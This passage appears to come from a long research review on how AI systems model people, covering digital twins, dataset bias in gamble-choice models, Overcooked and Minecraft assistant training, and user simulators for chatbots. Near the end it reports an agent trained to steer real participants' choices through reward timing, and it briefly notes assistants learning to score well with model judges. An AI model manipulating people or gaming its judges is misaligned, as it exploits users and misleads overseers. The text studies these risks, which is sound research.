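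Saxena and colleagues did not train the decision models on human choices, but suggest doing so as a next step. They also acknowledge that the models may have learned from published accounts of these studies.

### Digital twins of particular people

Simulating a particular person is harder than simulating a population. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested "digital twins", which are language models meant to answer as a specific person would. Each twin received that person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, abilities, economic preferences and background. The researchers then asked 1,784 people and their twins new questions, in 19 sub-studies with 164 outcomes.

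The average correlation between the twins' answers and their humans' answers was only about 0.20. On an accuracy scale where 1 means that every answer matched, the twins scored 0.748, equivalent to an average error of about 1.5 points on a scale from 1 to 7. A model given no information about the person scored 0.734, and one given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746.

Peng and colleagues identified five distortions:

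| Distortion | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Too little individuality | Answers varied less among twins than among people for 154 of the 164 outcomes |
| Stereotyping | Twins' answers were closer to those of models given only demographic facts than to their own humans' answers |
| Uneven representation | Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes or moderate political views |
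| Ideological bias | Twins trusted other people more, and were more accepting of hiring by algorithm |
| Excessive rationality | Twins answered factual questions too well and failed to show some common biases |

The correlation is low partly because people are hard to predict. Peng and colleagues also trained a standard learning algorithm on other people's answers to the same new questions. It needed answers from about 180 people to match the twins, and even with answers from 650, its correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins used none of these answers, so they did extract some useful information.

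GPT-4.1 gave the best overall results, ahead of the newer GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Centaur, which was trained on millions of choices, did worse than GPT as a basis for twins, possibly because of its older base model or the format of the questions. Even so, the result shows that such training does not guarantee better predictions of a particular person's answers.

The twins also showed a strong default effect, the tendency to keep whichever option is already selected, in a well-known experiment but not in a new one. The language model's training data probably included the well-known result. A model can therefore reproduce a bias in a published experiment and still fail to predict it in a new situation.

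### When the people change and when the questions change

Networks trained on the online gambles in choices13k also predicted laboratory choices poorly. Thomas and colleagues investigated why in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*.

Thomas and colleagues compared a network trained on the online choices with one trained on the laboratory choices. The online network's predictions were closer to 50%, especially when one gamble was clearly better. Some of these gambles were better by any reasonable standard, so different tastes were unlikely to explain the gap. Thomas and colleagues suspected that the online participants had chosen more randomly.

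To test this, they built a model in which some participants guess and the rest choose as the laboratory network predicts, with added noise. The model explained more than half of the discrepancy between the datasets. Adding the noise cut the laboratory network's squared error on the online choices by about 45% but nearly tripled its error on the laboratory choices, so the noise was specific to the online data.

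Suppose 90% of attentive people choose the better of two gambles, but 30% of online participants guess at random. The share of online participants who choose the better gamble is then 78% (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5). A network trained on their choices learns to predict 78%, which is right for that group but too low for attentive people, because it treats guessing as part of how people judge gambles. Collecting more choices in the same way would only make the 78% estimate more precise.

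In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) examined when a theory carries over to new data better than a flexible learning algorithm. They used data from many groups of participants who had stated what gambles were worth to them. When the training and test data came from the same group, the algorithms usually predicted slightly better than expected utility theory and prospect theory.

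They then trained each model on some groups and tested it on others, dividing its error by the lowest error that any of the models could achieve when fitted to the new group. This ratio was usually between 1.02 and 2.62 for prospect theory, and between 1.02 and 6.42 for a random forest, one of the algorithms. The random forest could match prospect theory on a new group, but its error could also be much larger.

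This difference disappeared when Andrews and colleagues looked only at groups that had valued the same gambles. The theories had an advantage only when the questions changed. The choices13k results fit this pattern. Even BEAST did little better than the laboratory network on the online choices, because neither allowed for so much guessing.

Centaur's test with the third option seems to contradict this, since the fitted model did better even though the questions had changed. But Centaur was trained on a wide range of experiments, including some with more than three options, while the specialised model's settings came from a single two-option task. The algorithms that Andrews and colleagues tested were trained on only one kind of question. Fitted models may therefore work on new questions if their training data are varied enough. Adding theory can also help, as it did when BEAST-GB predicted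 behaviour in new experimental settings.

A fitted model is most likely to capture how people behave when its data cover the kinds of decision it will have to predict, made with similar care. If its accuracy depends on guessing, repeated questions or famous results, it is more likely to have learned the peculiarities of its dataset. Testing it on new participants from the same experiment cannot reveal this, because they answered the same questions under the same conditions. The navigation company would learn more by testing its model on drivers in a city that already has a toll.

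## Which human models make better partners in shared tasks

Programs have beaten expert human players at Go and other games after training through self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. They had no model of human error and did not need one, because they were competing against people rather than helping them.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, illustrate the difference between competition and cooperation with two small games in which the AI moves first and the person second. In the competitive game, the AI assumes that the person will play perfectly and takes the branch that guarantees it 3 points. When the person makes a mistake, the AI gets 7. In the cooperative game, both players receive the same score. Again expecting perfect play, the AI takes the branch that leads to 8 points if the person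 responds well. When the person makes a mistake, both get 1, the lowest score in the game.

An opponent's mistakes can only help a player who has prepared for perfect play, but a partner's mistakes hurt a player who was relying on it, so in the second game the AI needs to know how likely the person is to make a mistake. If the AI could instead take a branch worth 5 whatever the person did, it should try for the 8 only when the person will respond well more than 57% of the time.

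### Training with a cloned human player

Carroll and colleagues tested this in Overcooked, the soup-making game. Players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and deliver it in a dish for 20 points. The researchers designed five kitchens, including some where players easily block each other and one where neither player can finish a soup alone.

They recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen and divided the games into two sets. They used behaviour cloning on the first set to make an imitation of a human player, then used reinforcement learning to train an AI cook with this clone as its partner. They made another clone, the proxy, from the second set and used it only for testing.

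Cooks trained by self-play did very well with their own copies and much worse with the proxy. The cook trained with a clone did better with the proxy than they did, though not as well as one trained with the proxy itself. That last gap shows how much the remaining errors in the human model reduced performance.

The advantage was smaller with real people. Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people online and gave each one type of AI partner. The cook trained with a clone scored higher than both types of self-play cook in three kitchens, and about the same as the better of them in the other two. The researchers left out games in which people mostly watched the AI or got in its way. With those games included, the advantage over ordinary self-play was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

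The self-play cooks had rigid habits. In one kitchen, they used only the top pot and waited there for soup while the person filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they would go only one way round and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. People learned to work around these habits, which probably raised the self-play cooks' scores. The proxy could not adapt in this way, so tests with it understated how well the self-play cooks did with people.

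Using a human model can also make an AI a worse partner. In two of the kitchens, Carroll and colleagues tested planners that searched for the best sequence of moves. A planner given an exact model of the proxy did well. But when the planner used the other clone as its human model, it did worse with the proxy than one that planned for a perfect partner, because the planner and the proxy often got stuck repeating the same moves.

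The clones came from the same group of players, so the model was probably not far wrong. But to keep the calculations manageable, the researchers made every player always take its most likely action. The planner therefore treated a rough guess about its partner as a certainty, and neither player made the random move that could have ended a deadlock. Like the earlier results on overestimating β, this result is stronger evidence against overconfidence in a human model than against cloned models in general.

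Carroll and colleagues could not rule out another explanation for their main result, though they thought it unlikely. Training with a clone may have helped because it exposed the AI cook to more varied situations, not because the clone resembled a person. If so, a sufficiently varied set of artificial partners might work just as well, without any human data.

### Training with partners of different skill

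Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tested that possibility with a method called Fictitious Co-Play. They trained 32 agents separately by self-play and saved three versions of each: one from before training, one that earned about half its final score, and one from the end of training. They then trained a new AI cook with all 96 as partners. The partners no longer learned, so the new cook had to adapt to them.

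Training the partners separately gives them different habits, such as passing on the left or on the right. The saved versions give them different levels of skill, and these differences in skill mattered most. The new cook and a clone of a human player delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 when the cook had trained without the untrained and half-trained partners. When the cook was tested with an untrained partner, leaving those partners out of its training reduced the average from 8.6 to 1.0.

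In a study with 114 people, teams with this cook delivered more soup than teams with a self-play cook or one trained with a clone. People also preferred it to the other two, though the preference over the cook trained with a clone was only just significant (p = 0.047). It used both pots about equally, as people did, while the other cooks strongly favoured one.

A half-trained agent is a crude built-in model of limited skill. In chess, weakening an engine did not reproduce the mistakes people make, and there is no reason to think that half-trained cooking agents make human mistakes either. But a training partner can be useful without predicting people accurately, because the AI can learn from it to cope with someone who is slow, stands in the way or does things in an unexpected order.

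However, the comparison put cloning at a disadvantage, because Strouse and colleagues collected only five human games per kitchen, compared with about 16 in the earlier study, and used half of them to make the clone used in training. Their result shows that varied artificial partners can beat a human model made from very little data.

### Giving partners hidden preferences

All the partners in Fictitious Co-Play learned to maximise the game's score, though some had not got very far. A person may have other preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a kitchen where players can make soup from three onions or from three tomatoes. A mixture earns nothing. The tomatoes are further away, so every partner trained for the score learns to make only onion soup. An AI cook trained with these partners has never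 worked with anyone who uses tomatoes, so when a person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, the AI adds onions and ruins it.

Yu and colleagues' method, Hidden-Utility Self-Play, builds such preferences into the training partners. Each partner has its own reward function:

hidden reward = sum over events of (weight of the event × number of times it happens)

The method works as follows:

1. List events that a player might care about, such as picking up a dish or putting a tomato in a pot, and choose a weight for each at random from a short list.
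2. Train two agents together. One maximises the hidden reward, and the other maximises the game's score.
3. Repeat this 36 times, then keep 18 of the agents with hidden rewards, chosen so that their behaviour differs as much as possible.
4. Add 18 agents that were trained for the game's score, including some from early in training.
5. Train the final AI cook with partners drawn at random from this group, rewarding it only for the game's score.

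In the tomato kitchen, the possible weights for putting an onion or a tomato in a pot are −10, 0 and 10. A partner that draws 10 for tomatoes and −10 for onions gains 30 points of hidden reward by filling a pot with tomatoes and loses 30 by filling it with onions, so it will tend to use tomatoes even though onion soup earns more in the game.

This method clearly builds in irrationality, at least as measured by the game's score, though the designers draw its strength at random instead of estimating it from data. Yu and colleagues prove that any fixed way of playing is a best response under some hidden reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann relied on a similar freedom in choosing a reward function to show that behaviour cannot reveal what someone wants. That freedom is useful here because the designers want to generate many kinds of behaviour and do not need to know which reward function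 is true.

The method worked well with a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in the pot. The team scored 278 on average, while three methods, including Fictitious Co-Play, whose training partners had no hidden preferences, scored 16 to 23 with the same partner.

Yu and colleagues then recruited 60 volunteers, 12 for each of five kitchens. The volunteers first played freely with four AI cooks and ranked them by helpfulness. They preferred the cook trained with hidden preferences in every kitchen except the ring-shaped one, where a cook trained with another method ranked slightly higher.

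Next, the volunteers tried to score as many points as possible. The new cook had a clear lead in two kitchens. In one of them, Counter Circuit, where players can save time by passing onions across a central counter, it led by about one soup per game. In the tomato kitchen, the new cook spoiled fewer soups and was the only one that ever added tomatoes to a pot that already had some. Its average score there was still slightly lower, at about 319 compared with 322 to 336 for the others, but scores varied a lot from game to game. People who were trying to win had little reason to insist on tomatoes, so the new cook's ability to adapt to that preference did not raise its score overall.

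The study did not include a cook trained with a clone, so it did not test whether random preferences are better than a model fitted to people. The method still needs designers who know which events people might care about.

### Adding a small amount of human data

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, combined the two approaches in a method called GAMMA. They trained a two-part network on recorded games between simulated players. The first part summarises a player's style in 16 numbers, and the second predicts the player's next action from those numbers and the game so far. Picking new numbers produces a new partner, whose style may fall between those of the original players.

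To make these partners more human-like, Liang and colleagues summarised a small set of human games in the same way. They then sampled new partners with styles close to the human average and adjusted the second part of the network to fit the human games.

Eighty people played with nine AI cooks in Counter Circuit and in a harder, two-ingredient version. The table shows average scores for seven of the cooks. The "more varied" agents come from a method that rewards a group of self-play agents for behaving differently from one another.

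| Partners used in training | Human data | Counter Circuit | Two-ingredient version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play agents | No | 26 | 34 |
| GAMMA, based on those agents | No | 58 | 65 |
| More varied self-play agents | No | 76 | 64 |
| GAMMA, based on those agents | No | 81 | 88 |
| Clone of a human player | Yes | 54 | 85 |
| GAMMA, based on human games alone | Yes | 60 | 78 |
| GAMMA, based on varied agents and human games | Yes | 91 | 93 |

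The combination scored highest in both kitchens. But in the harder one, its lead over the cook trained with a clone was not statistically significant, so we cannot be confident that the simulated partners improved the score there.

The cook trained with a clone also beat Fictitious Co-Play in both kitchens, which reverses Strouse and colleagues' result. This may be partly because Liang and colleagues used eight self-play agents instead of 32, and more human data. The number of agents is unlikely to explain the whole reversal, because when Strouse and colleagues tried eight, deliveries with a cloned player fell only from 10.6 to 9.1.

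Variety among simulated partners helps only if it includes the things people do, and GAMMA cannot supply a strategy missing from its data. One group of simulated players never learned to make tomato soup, so the partners based on them never made it either, and the resulting AI cook did poorly with people in the two-ingredient kitchen.

### Harder partners and unfamiliar kitchens

Picking partners at random wastes time on those the AI can already work with. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, search for partners that the AI handles badly. The danger is that such a search will find partners who do nothing or sabotage the game, and a cook cannot learn much from them. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore look for a high value of:

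regret = score of the partner with a copy of itself − score of the partner with the AI

If a partner scores 100 with its own copy and 40 with the AI, the regret is 60, and the AI has something to learn. A partner who stands in a corner scores nothing with its own copy, so there is no regret. The search also uses a fixed GAMMA network trained on cooperative play, which makes sabotage less likely.

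In a test with 40 people, this method scored 38% higher than the previous best in the two-ingredient kitchen. In Counter Circuit, it did about as well as GAMMA. It used no human data and beat a cook trained with a clone. However, Chaudhary and colleagues compared it with the version of GAMMA based only on simulated players, not the stronger version that added human games.

In all these studies, the AI cooks had trained in the same kitchens where they later worked with people. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, by Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), reports that there are over 700 papers on new partners in Overcooked and that almost all of them vary only the partner. Zhang and colleagues also varied the kitchen. They trained a group of self-play agents on a wide range of computer-generated kitchens, then trained an AI cook with those agents across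 similar kitchens.

Methods trained in a single kitchen failed almost completely on 100 new kitchens. In a test with 73 people in two of the original kitchens, the new cook scored higher than five other methods, although it had never practised in either kitchen and most of the others had. People also found it more adaptable and less frustrating. The study did not pair these people with a cook trained on human data.

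This supports the possibility, which Carroll and colleagues could not rule out, that practice in enough different situations can replace at least some knowledge of people. But the AI cook still learned a model of its partners, from simulated players instead of people. Zhang and colleagues also trained it to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on what its partner does. The network's internal calculations came to reflect the partner's skill, and removing the prediction task made the cook worse at working with new AI partners.

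### Helping someone build a house

In Overcooked, the AI knows the goal. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, studied a harder problem in the building game Minecraft. A person sees a blueprint of a house and starts to build it. The assistant cannot see the blueprint, so it has to infer from the person's actions which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses to build. Each correct change to a block earns a point, and a wrong one loses a point.

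Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated people for the assistant to practise with. Two were trained by reinforcement learning to build the house efficiently. One used the PPO algorithm, set up to approximate Boltzmann rationality, and the other used AlphaZero, which also plans ahead. Three were clones of human players, and three used piKL, which plans towards the goal while staying close to a clone's behaviour. The clones learned from only 18 building sessions by five people.

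The table shows how well four of the models predicted the actions of people building alone, and how much of a house each model built by itself. A lower loss means better predictions.

| Human model | Loss | Built after 10 minutes | Built after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Behaviour cloning | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
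| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

A loss of 12.23 means the PPO model typically gave a person's actual next action a probability of about 1 in 200,000. The clone typically gave it about 15%, and piKL about 14%. But the clone built much more slowly than people did, probably because each small error led to a situation its training data did not cover, where it made more errors. Planning kept the piKL model from drifting in this way, and its predictions were only slightly less accurate than the clone's.

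piKL's realistic pace is partly due to tuning. Laidlaw and colleagues tried three settings of the balance between planning and imitation, and chose the one at which the model built about as fast as real people. The model finished 82% of the house in 10 minutes with more planning, and 65% with less. Adjusting this one number was therefore enough to correct the clone's main fault.

They trained an assistant with each of the eight human models, then tested each assistant with all eight. The piKL models produced the best assistants overall, and the PPO and AlphaZero models produced the worst. One likely reason is that a nearly perfect builder leaves an assistant little to do and few mistakes to learn from. Designers who chose a human model by predictive accuracy alone would have picked the clone, which had the lowest loss but did not produce the best assistant.

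The training method also affected how much the assistant built, so an assistant's poor performance does not prove that the human model was poor. When the same clone simulated the person, assistants trained with PPO built at most 7% of the house, while one trained with AssistanceZero, Laidlaw and colleagues' own method, built 27%.

Sixteen people then built a house alone and with each of three assistants, and rated how helpful each assistant was on a scale from 1 to 5. The assistant trained with piKL averaged 3.1, compared with 1.7 for an AI trained to imitate a human assistant and 4.0 for an expert human assistant. People needed significantly fewer actions with the piKL-trained assistant than when they built alone. They were particularly impressed that it learned from corrections. For example, if it built a wall too high and the person removed a block or two, it removed the rest of the extra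 blocks.

Nobody in the study used an assistant trained with any of the seven human models other than piKL, so these ratings do not show that piKL is the best human model for work with real people. The study compared the human models only in simulation, and six of the eight simulated people came from the same five players.

### How far the results from games go

In these studies, the AI systems that worked best with people had trained with partners who made mistakes or had habits of their own. Some of those partners were based on human data, but others were not. A human model used to train a partner therefore doesn't need to be as accurate as one used to infer what someone wants. If an AI cook trains with 36 kinds of partner, each with a different reward function, it may still learn to step aside even if only a few of them resemble real people. But an observer who attributed the wrong one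 of those reward functions to a person would be wrong about what that person wants.

Tests with simulated people are a poor substitute for tests with real ones. Yu and colleagues found that commonly used clones reproduce only a narrow range of the ways people divide the cooking and delivering. An AI trained with one clone can also learn to exploit quirks which that clone shares with the one used for testing. Liang and colleagues' combined method did no better in the end than the cook trained with a clone when tested with a clone, but it scored 70% higher when tested with people in Counter Circuit.

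Results differ even among tests with people, partly because people adapt. In Counter Circuit, Fictitious Co-Play scored about 91% as much as the more varied self-play agents in Yu and colleagues' study, but only 34% as much in Liang and colleagues' study. Yu and colleagues slowed each AI to roughly human speed and let volunteers practise freely with it before the test. People who know a partner's habits can make up for many of its faults, so differences seen in a short first meeting may shrink with practice. The two studies also trained their agents differently, which may explain part of the gap.

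The games are also too short and simple to test many of the biases that psychologists have measured. A one-minute cooking game, for example, can't test whether people put off unpleasant work for days. Kwon and colleagues' cup-stacking robot benefited from a model of how people treat risk, but only ten people took part. None of the studies in Overcooked or Minecraft compared a built-in model of a known psychological bias with a fitted model on the same people.

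The games also don't test whether an AI can tell a preference from a mistake. In Minecraft, the blueprint specifies what the person is trying to build, so a block in the wrong place is an error. In the tomato kitchen, the AI cook learns to help with tomato soup because helping earns more points than ruining the soup, and it gets no reward for giving the person the soup they like.

These games are also easy to simulate. The final cook in Yu and colleagues' method practised for 100 million time steps, mostly with partners that behaved oddly, and spoiled soups did no harm. Strouse and colleagues warn that more complex games might require an unrealistic number of training partners to cover the ways people play. A robot that helps an elderly person out of bed would need a realistic simulation of the person's body as well as their decisions, and its designers could not let it learn from falls.

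## What happens when assistants are trained on simulated users

Chatbot developers face a milder version of this problem. An assistant that is still learning could waste people's time or cancel the wrong flight, so developers often let it practise with a user simulator, a model that plays the human side of a conversation. The simulator is usually another language model told to role-play as a user.

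Training usually works as follows:

1. The simulator receives a goal, such as making a text more concise. The assistant does not see this goal.
2. The simulator writes a message, the assistant replies, and they continue for several rounds.
3. A judge, often a third language model, scores the conversation.
4. Reinforcement learning makes replies that led to high scores more likely.

Developers also test assistants on simulated users. In τ-bench, a common test of customer-service agents, the simulator plays a customer who wants to change a flight or return an order, and a program checks whether the agent made the right changes to the company's database.

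A user simulator is a human model, since it determines how likely the user is to complain, leave something out or give up. When developers simply tell a language model to play a user, they neither specify how people err nor fit the model to users' behaviour. Their assumptions about people come from the model's earlier training, which taught it to be helpful, clear and patient, so the simulated user tends to be like that too.

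### The assumption that people are rational

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) measured part of this assumption in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*. They asked five models from 2024 which gamble a person would choose in each of 9,831 problems from choices13k. The models were two versions of Llama 3, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o.

When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule of always choosing the gamble with the higher average payoff, compared with only 0.48 for people's real choices. The correlation for the smallest model's predictions was 0.57, so the more capable model predicted more rational choices.

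The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the models' reasoned predictions were all-or-nothing, like the rule's, while the human data were shares of people. But when Liu and colleagues asked the models to predict shares instead, the correlations with the rule were only slightly lower.

Without the reasoning, GPT-4o followed the rule much less (0.28), but its correlation with people's choices also fell, from 0.61 to 0.48. GPT-4 Turbo seemed to ignore the probabilities in some problems. GPT-4o came closer to human choices when asked to predict what monkeys would do.

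In a second task, the models saw 47 choices between groups of sweets and ranked them by how strongly each one showed that the person liked a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's rankings. People also interpret each other's choices as rational, though those choices often aren't. A simulated user can therefore seem realistic to a developer because the developer and the model both assume that people choose more rationally than they do.

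Newer models have not clearly lost this tendency. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models that reason before answering made consistently more rational choices than those that do not. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, but often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs. Both studies measured the models' own choices, so they are only indirect evidence of what the models expect from people.

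A later version of *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) repeated Oprea's experiment with lotteries and mirrors on language models. The more capable models mostly valued each option at its average payoff. When the prompt described them as "very bad at math", they produced the fourfold pattern instead, so they had evidently learned something about how people err but did not show it by default.

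### Changing only the simulator

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether an unrealistic simulator produces a worse assistant. They trained copies of one small assistant with different simulators and kept everything else the same, including the judges.

One simulator was a language model told to role-play as a user. Another was the same model after behaviour cloning, in which it was fine-tuned on users' messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

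The researchers then recruited 283 people, who each chose a writing task, such as a blog post about learning a language. Each person worked with two assistants side by side for at least five rounds and picked the better reply each time.

| Comparison | Win rate for the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the role-playing model, against the original assistant | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
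| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against the original assistant | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against the one trained with the role-playing model | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training the assistant with the role-playing model produced no measurable benefit for people, although the assistant's score with that simulator rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. Like the Overcooked agents trained by self-play, it had learned to work with one kind of partner. With the fine-tuned simulator as the user, it scored only 72.9, while the assistant trained with that simulator scored 82.5.

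The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator did not have this weakness. It scored 88.7 with the role-playing model, although it had never been trained with that model.

Suh and colleagues also tried to make the role-playing model more realistic. In one version, the first message came from a real user, and in another, the prompt included a persona, such as an impatient user who expects short answers. They compared the resulting assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations with a checklist of requirements for each reply.

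| Simulator used in training | Wins against the original assistant | Checklist items met |
|---|---|---|
| None (original assistant) | – | 51.1% |
| Role-playing model | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Role-playing model, real first message | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Role-playing model with personas | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Larger role-playing model with personas | 63.3% | 59.2% |
| Fine-tuned, 7 billion parameters | 67.9% | 60.7% |
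| Fine-tuned, 14 billion parameters | 68.4% | 61.5% |
| Fine-tuned, 32 billion parameters | 75.0% | 64.8% |

Personas helped but did not close the gap. Replacing the role-playing model with a newer 32-billion-parameter model did not significantly improve the results, in the statistical sense. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger model writes more fluently but no more like a user. The fine-tuned simulators did improve with size, mostly between 14 and 32 billion parameters, probably because a larger model can learn more from the same human data.

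The fine-tuned simulator's advantage over the basic role-playing model was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 percentage points on the checklist. The difference was not significant in mathematics or coding, where success depends more on finding a correct answer than on understanding what the user wants.

WildBench and the fine-tuned simulator both draw on WildChat. The test conversations were not in the training data, but they came from the same kind of user, which may have favoured this simulator. The study with 283 people does not have this problem and showed a smaller gain. But those people never tried an assistant trained with personas, so the study cannot show whether personas would have been enough to produce a gain with real users.

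The assistants in the main experiments also had only 3 billion parameters. A stronger assistant may already cope with vague or impatient users and gain less from training with realistic simulated users. Language models supplied all the rewards during training, so the assistants learned to score well with those judges as well as to satisfy the simulated users.

A larger experiment supports the main result, but it tested agents only with simulated users. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator on human conversations and on users' own accounts of why they sent each message. Agents that practised with it across eight environments did better than agents that practised with GPT-5.5 as the user. This held with all nine test simulators, none of which was used in training.

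### How simulated users differ from real ones

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customers in τ-bench with 451 people and compared these people with 31 simulators on the same 165 tasks. Their 0-to-100 index of similarity to people covers how users write, share information, ask for clarification, react to errors and rate the agent, as well as how often the agent succeeds. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7.

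The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with real people and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. Real people often sent very short messages and gave details only when they needed to. Most simulators made the agent's job easier by supplying details early and staying polite when it made mistakes.

Phan and colleagues report an even larger gap, with success rates of 82.4 to 84.4% for three newer simulators and the same human figure of 63.6%. However, they name a newer agent than the one Zhou and colleagues used, so some of the increase may come from the agent rather than the simulators.

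Simulators also rate the agent too highly. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 scored it much higher than people did on how human it seemed and whether they would use it again. Training on such ratings could reward an assistant for conversations that real users find robotic.

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compares the whole range of real and simulated users' behaviour. The researchers took 5,000 WildChat conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, and had 24 simulators pursue the same goals. A language model described each user's behaviour, and the researchers sorted the descriptions into 500 groups. They then compared how real and simulated users were spread across the groups, using a measure based on the KL divergence.

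Two sets of real users with similar goals differed by 0.028 in coding and 0.020 in writing. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the general-purpose model closest to real users, differed from them by 0.246 in coding and 0.466 in writing. In coding, it reproduced some behaviour well, such as rejecting a proposed solution and asking for another. It rarely produced the terse commands that real users give, and it added greetings, thanks and enthusiasm that they mostly leave out.

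Assistant training may partly explain why simulated users behave differently from real ones. In a preliminary test on writing, a small Qwen model behaved more like real users before this training than after it.

The two studies disagree about simulators fine-tuned on human conversations. In Mehri and colleagues' study, UserLM-8b, which was trained on WildChat, was the closest to real users on writing, although its training data overlapped with the test. On τ-bench, it scored only 62.0, well below the best role-playing models, and agents succeeded less often with it than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to trouble following the detailed instructions that define each customer's task.

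This is a common weakness of fitted models when they are used outside their data. WildChat users choose their own goals, while a τ-bench customer must follow a script about a particular order. Broader training seems to help, since Phan and colleagues' simulator, trained on many kinds of human simulation, scored higher than leading general-purpose models on Zhou and colleagues' index.

### Making simulated users difficult on purpose

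If simulated users are too cooperative, developers can tell them to be impatient, vague or stubborn. Shim, Song and colleagues, in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, build in four kinds of uncooperative behaviour. This approach needs little data and can cover situations that are rare in existing records. For example, to test whether an agent can cope with a customer who refuses to give an order number, a developer can simulate one.

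An assistant may benefit from such practice even if the personas are not very realistic, as the AI cooks did from training with varied partners. But language models tend to overdo persona instructions. *RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) calls this "Directive Amplification" and reports that hand-written directions push simulated users to unnatural extremes, which differ greatly between models. The same instruction to play an "impatient customer" may make one model mildly curt and another impossible to help.

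Zhou and colleagues wrote a persona prompt based on the differences they had found between people and simulators. In a small trial on 50 tasks, the prompt made some behaviour more human but lowered the overall score from 70.9 to 64.6, so correcting one habit can make others worse.

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) uses real conversations to decide which personas to keep. A language model repeatedly edits the code of a program that writes personas. After each edit, the simulated users talk to an agent, and the researchers score the results on two criteria. The first is how human-like each user is, as rated by a classifier trained on 19 features such as message length and politeness. The second is how well the group covers the range of real users, which stops the program from producing near-identical personas.

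On airline and retail tasks, the default simulator scored 57.1 out of 100 for similarity to people's behaviour. Using personas that a language model wrote in a single attempt lowered the score to 48.9, while using the evolved personas raised it to 74.5. The method worked about as well when it started from polite, patient and trusting personas, so the difficult behaviour came from the human data rather than the researchers' expectations.

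The features also show what the default simulator gets wrong:

| Feature | Real people | Evolved personas | Default simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per message | 9.2 | 11.4 | 54.6 |
| Words in the opening message | 20 | 13 | 72 |
| Rate of polite expressions | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| Rate of emotional expressions, such as "frustrated" | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.100 |

The default simulator wrote far too much, was too polite, and expressed emotion more than ten times as often as people did. Telling it to sound angry would make the excess emotion worse. Real customers were difficult mainly because they wrote so little. The evolved personas matched people much more closely, although their opening messages were even shorter than people's.

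People who read the conversations judged the evolved personas to be human 80.4% of the time, about as often as real customers (80.0%) and much more often than the default simulator (46.5%). Liu and colleagues' results are a reason not to rely on such judgements alone, since people can share a model's mistaken idea of how others behave. The 19 features are similarly limited because they describe how customers write, not how they decide whether to accept a refund.

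The researchers therefore also trained two agents, one on conversations with the default simulator and one on a mixture that included the evolved personas. In 239 live chats with 36 people, the second agent completed 36.4% of tasks, compared with 29.5% for the first. It took unwanted actions in 10.2% of chats, compared with 18.6% for the first. If each agent had about half the chats, the seven-point difference in task completion could easily be due to chance. The participants were also acting out assigned tasks, and on-screen cards suggested what they might say or do next, so their behaviour was not entirely spontaneous.

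Developers can't tell from a difficult persona, however realistic, how often they will meet such a user. *UserSWE* (2026), a test for coding agents, combines hand-written personas with frequencies taken from real coding sessions. Some of its simulated users describe a bug precisely, others describe it vaguely, and some start with a mistaken idea of its cause. If an agent fails with that last group, its developers can use the frequencies to estimate how much the failure matters.

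## The risks of exploiting, overruling and reshaping people

A realistic simulated user can help an assistant learn to cope with people's mistakes, but an agent could also use it to learn how to cause them. Even an accurate model of people can therefore do harm, and an inaccurate one can lead a system to override choices that were right for the person. Designers may also try to change people to fit the model.

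### Steering people with a model of their choices

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) tested whether a fitted model could help an agent steer real people. They fitted a neural network to people's choices in a task, trained an agent to influence that network, and then tried the agent on new participants.

In one task, people repeatedly chose between two squares on a screen, and some choices earned them a cent. An agent tried to make them favour one of the squares. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it could control only the timing. The 157 participants chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards.

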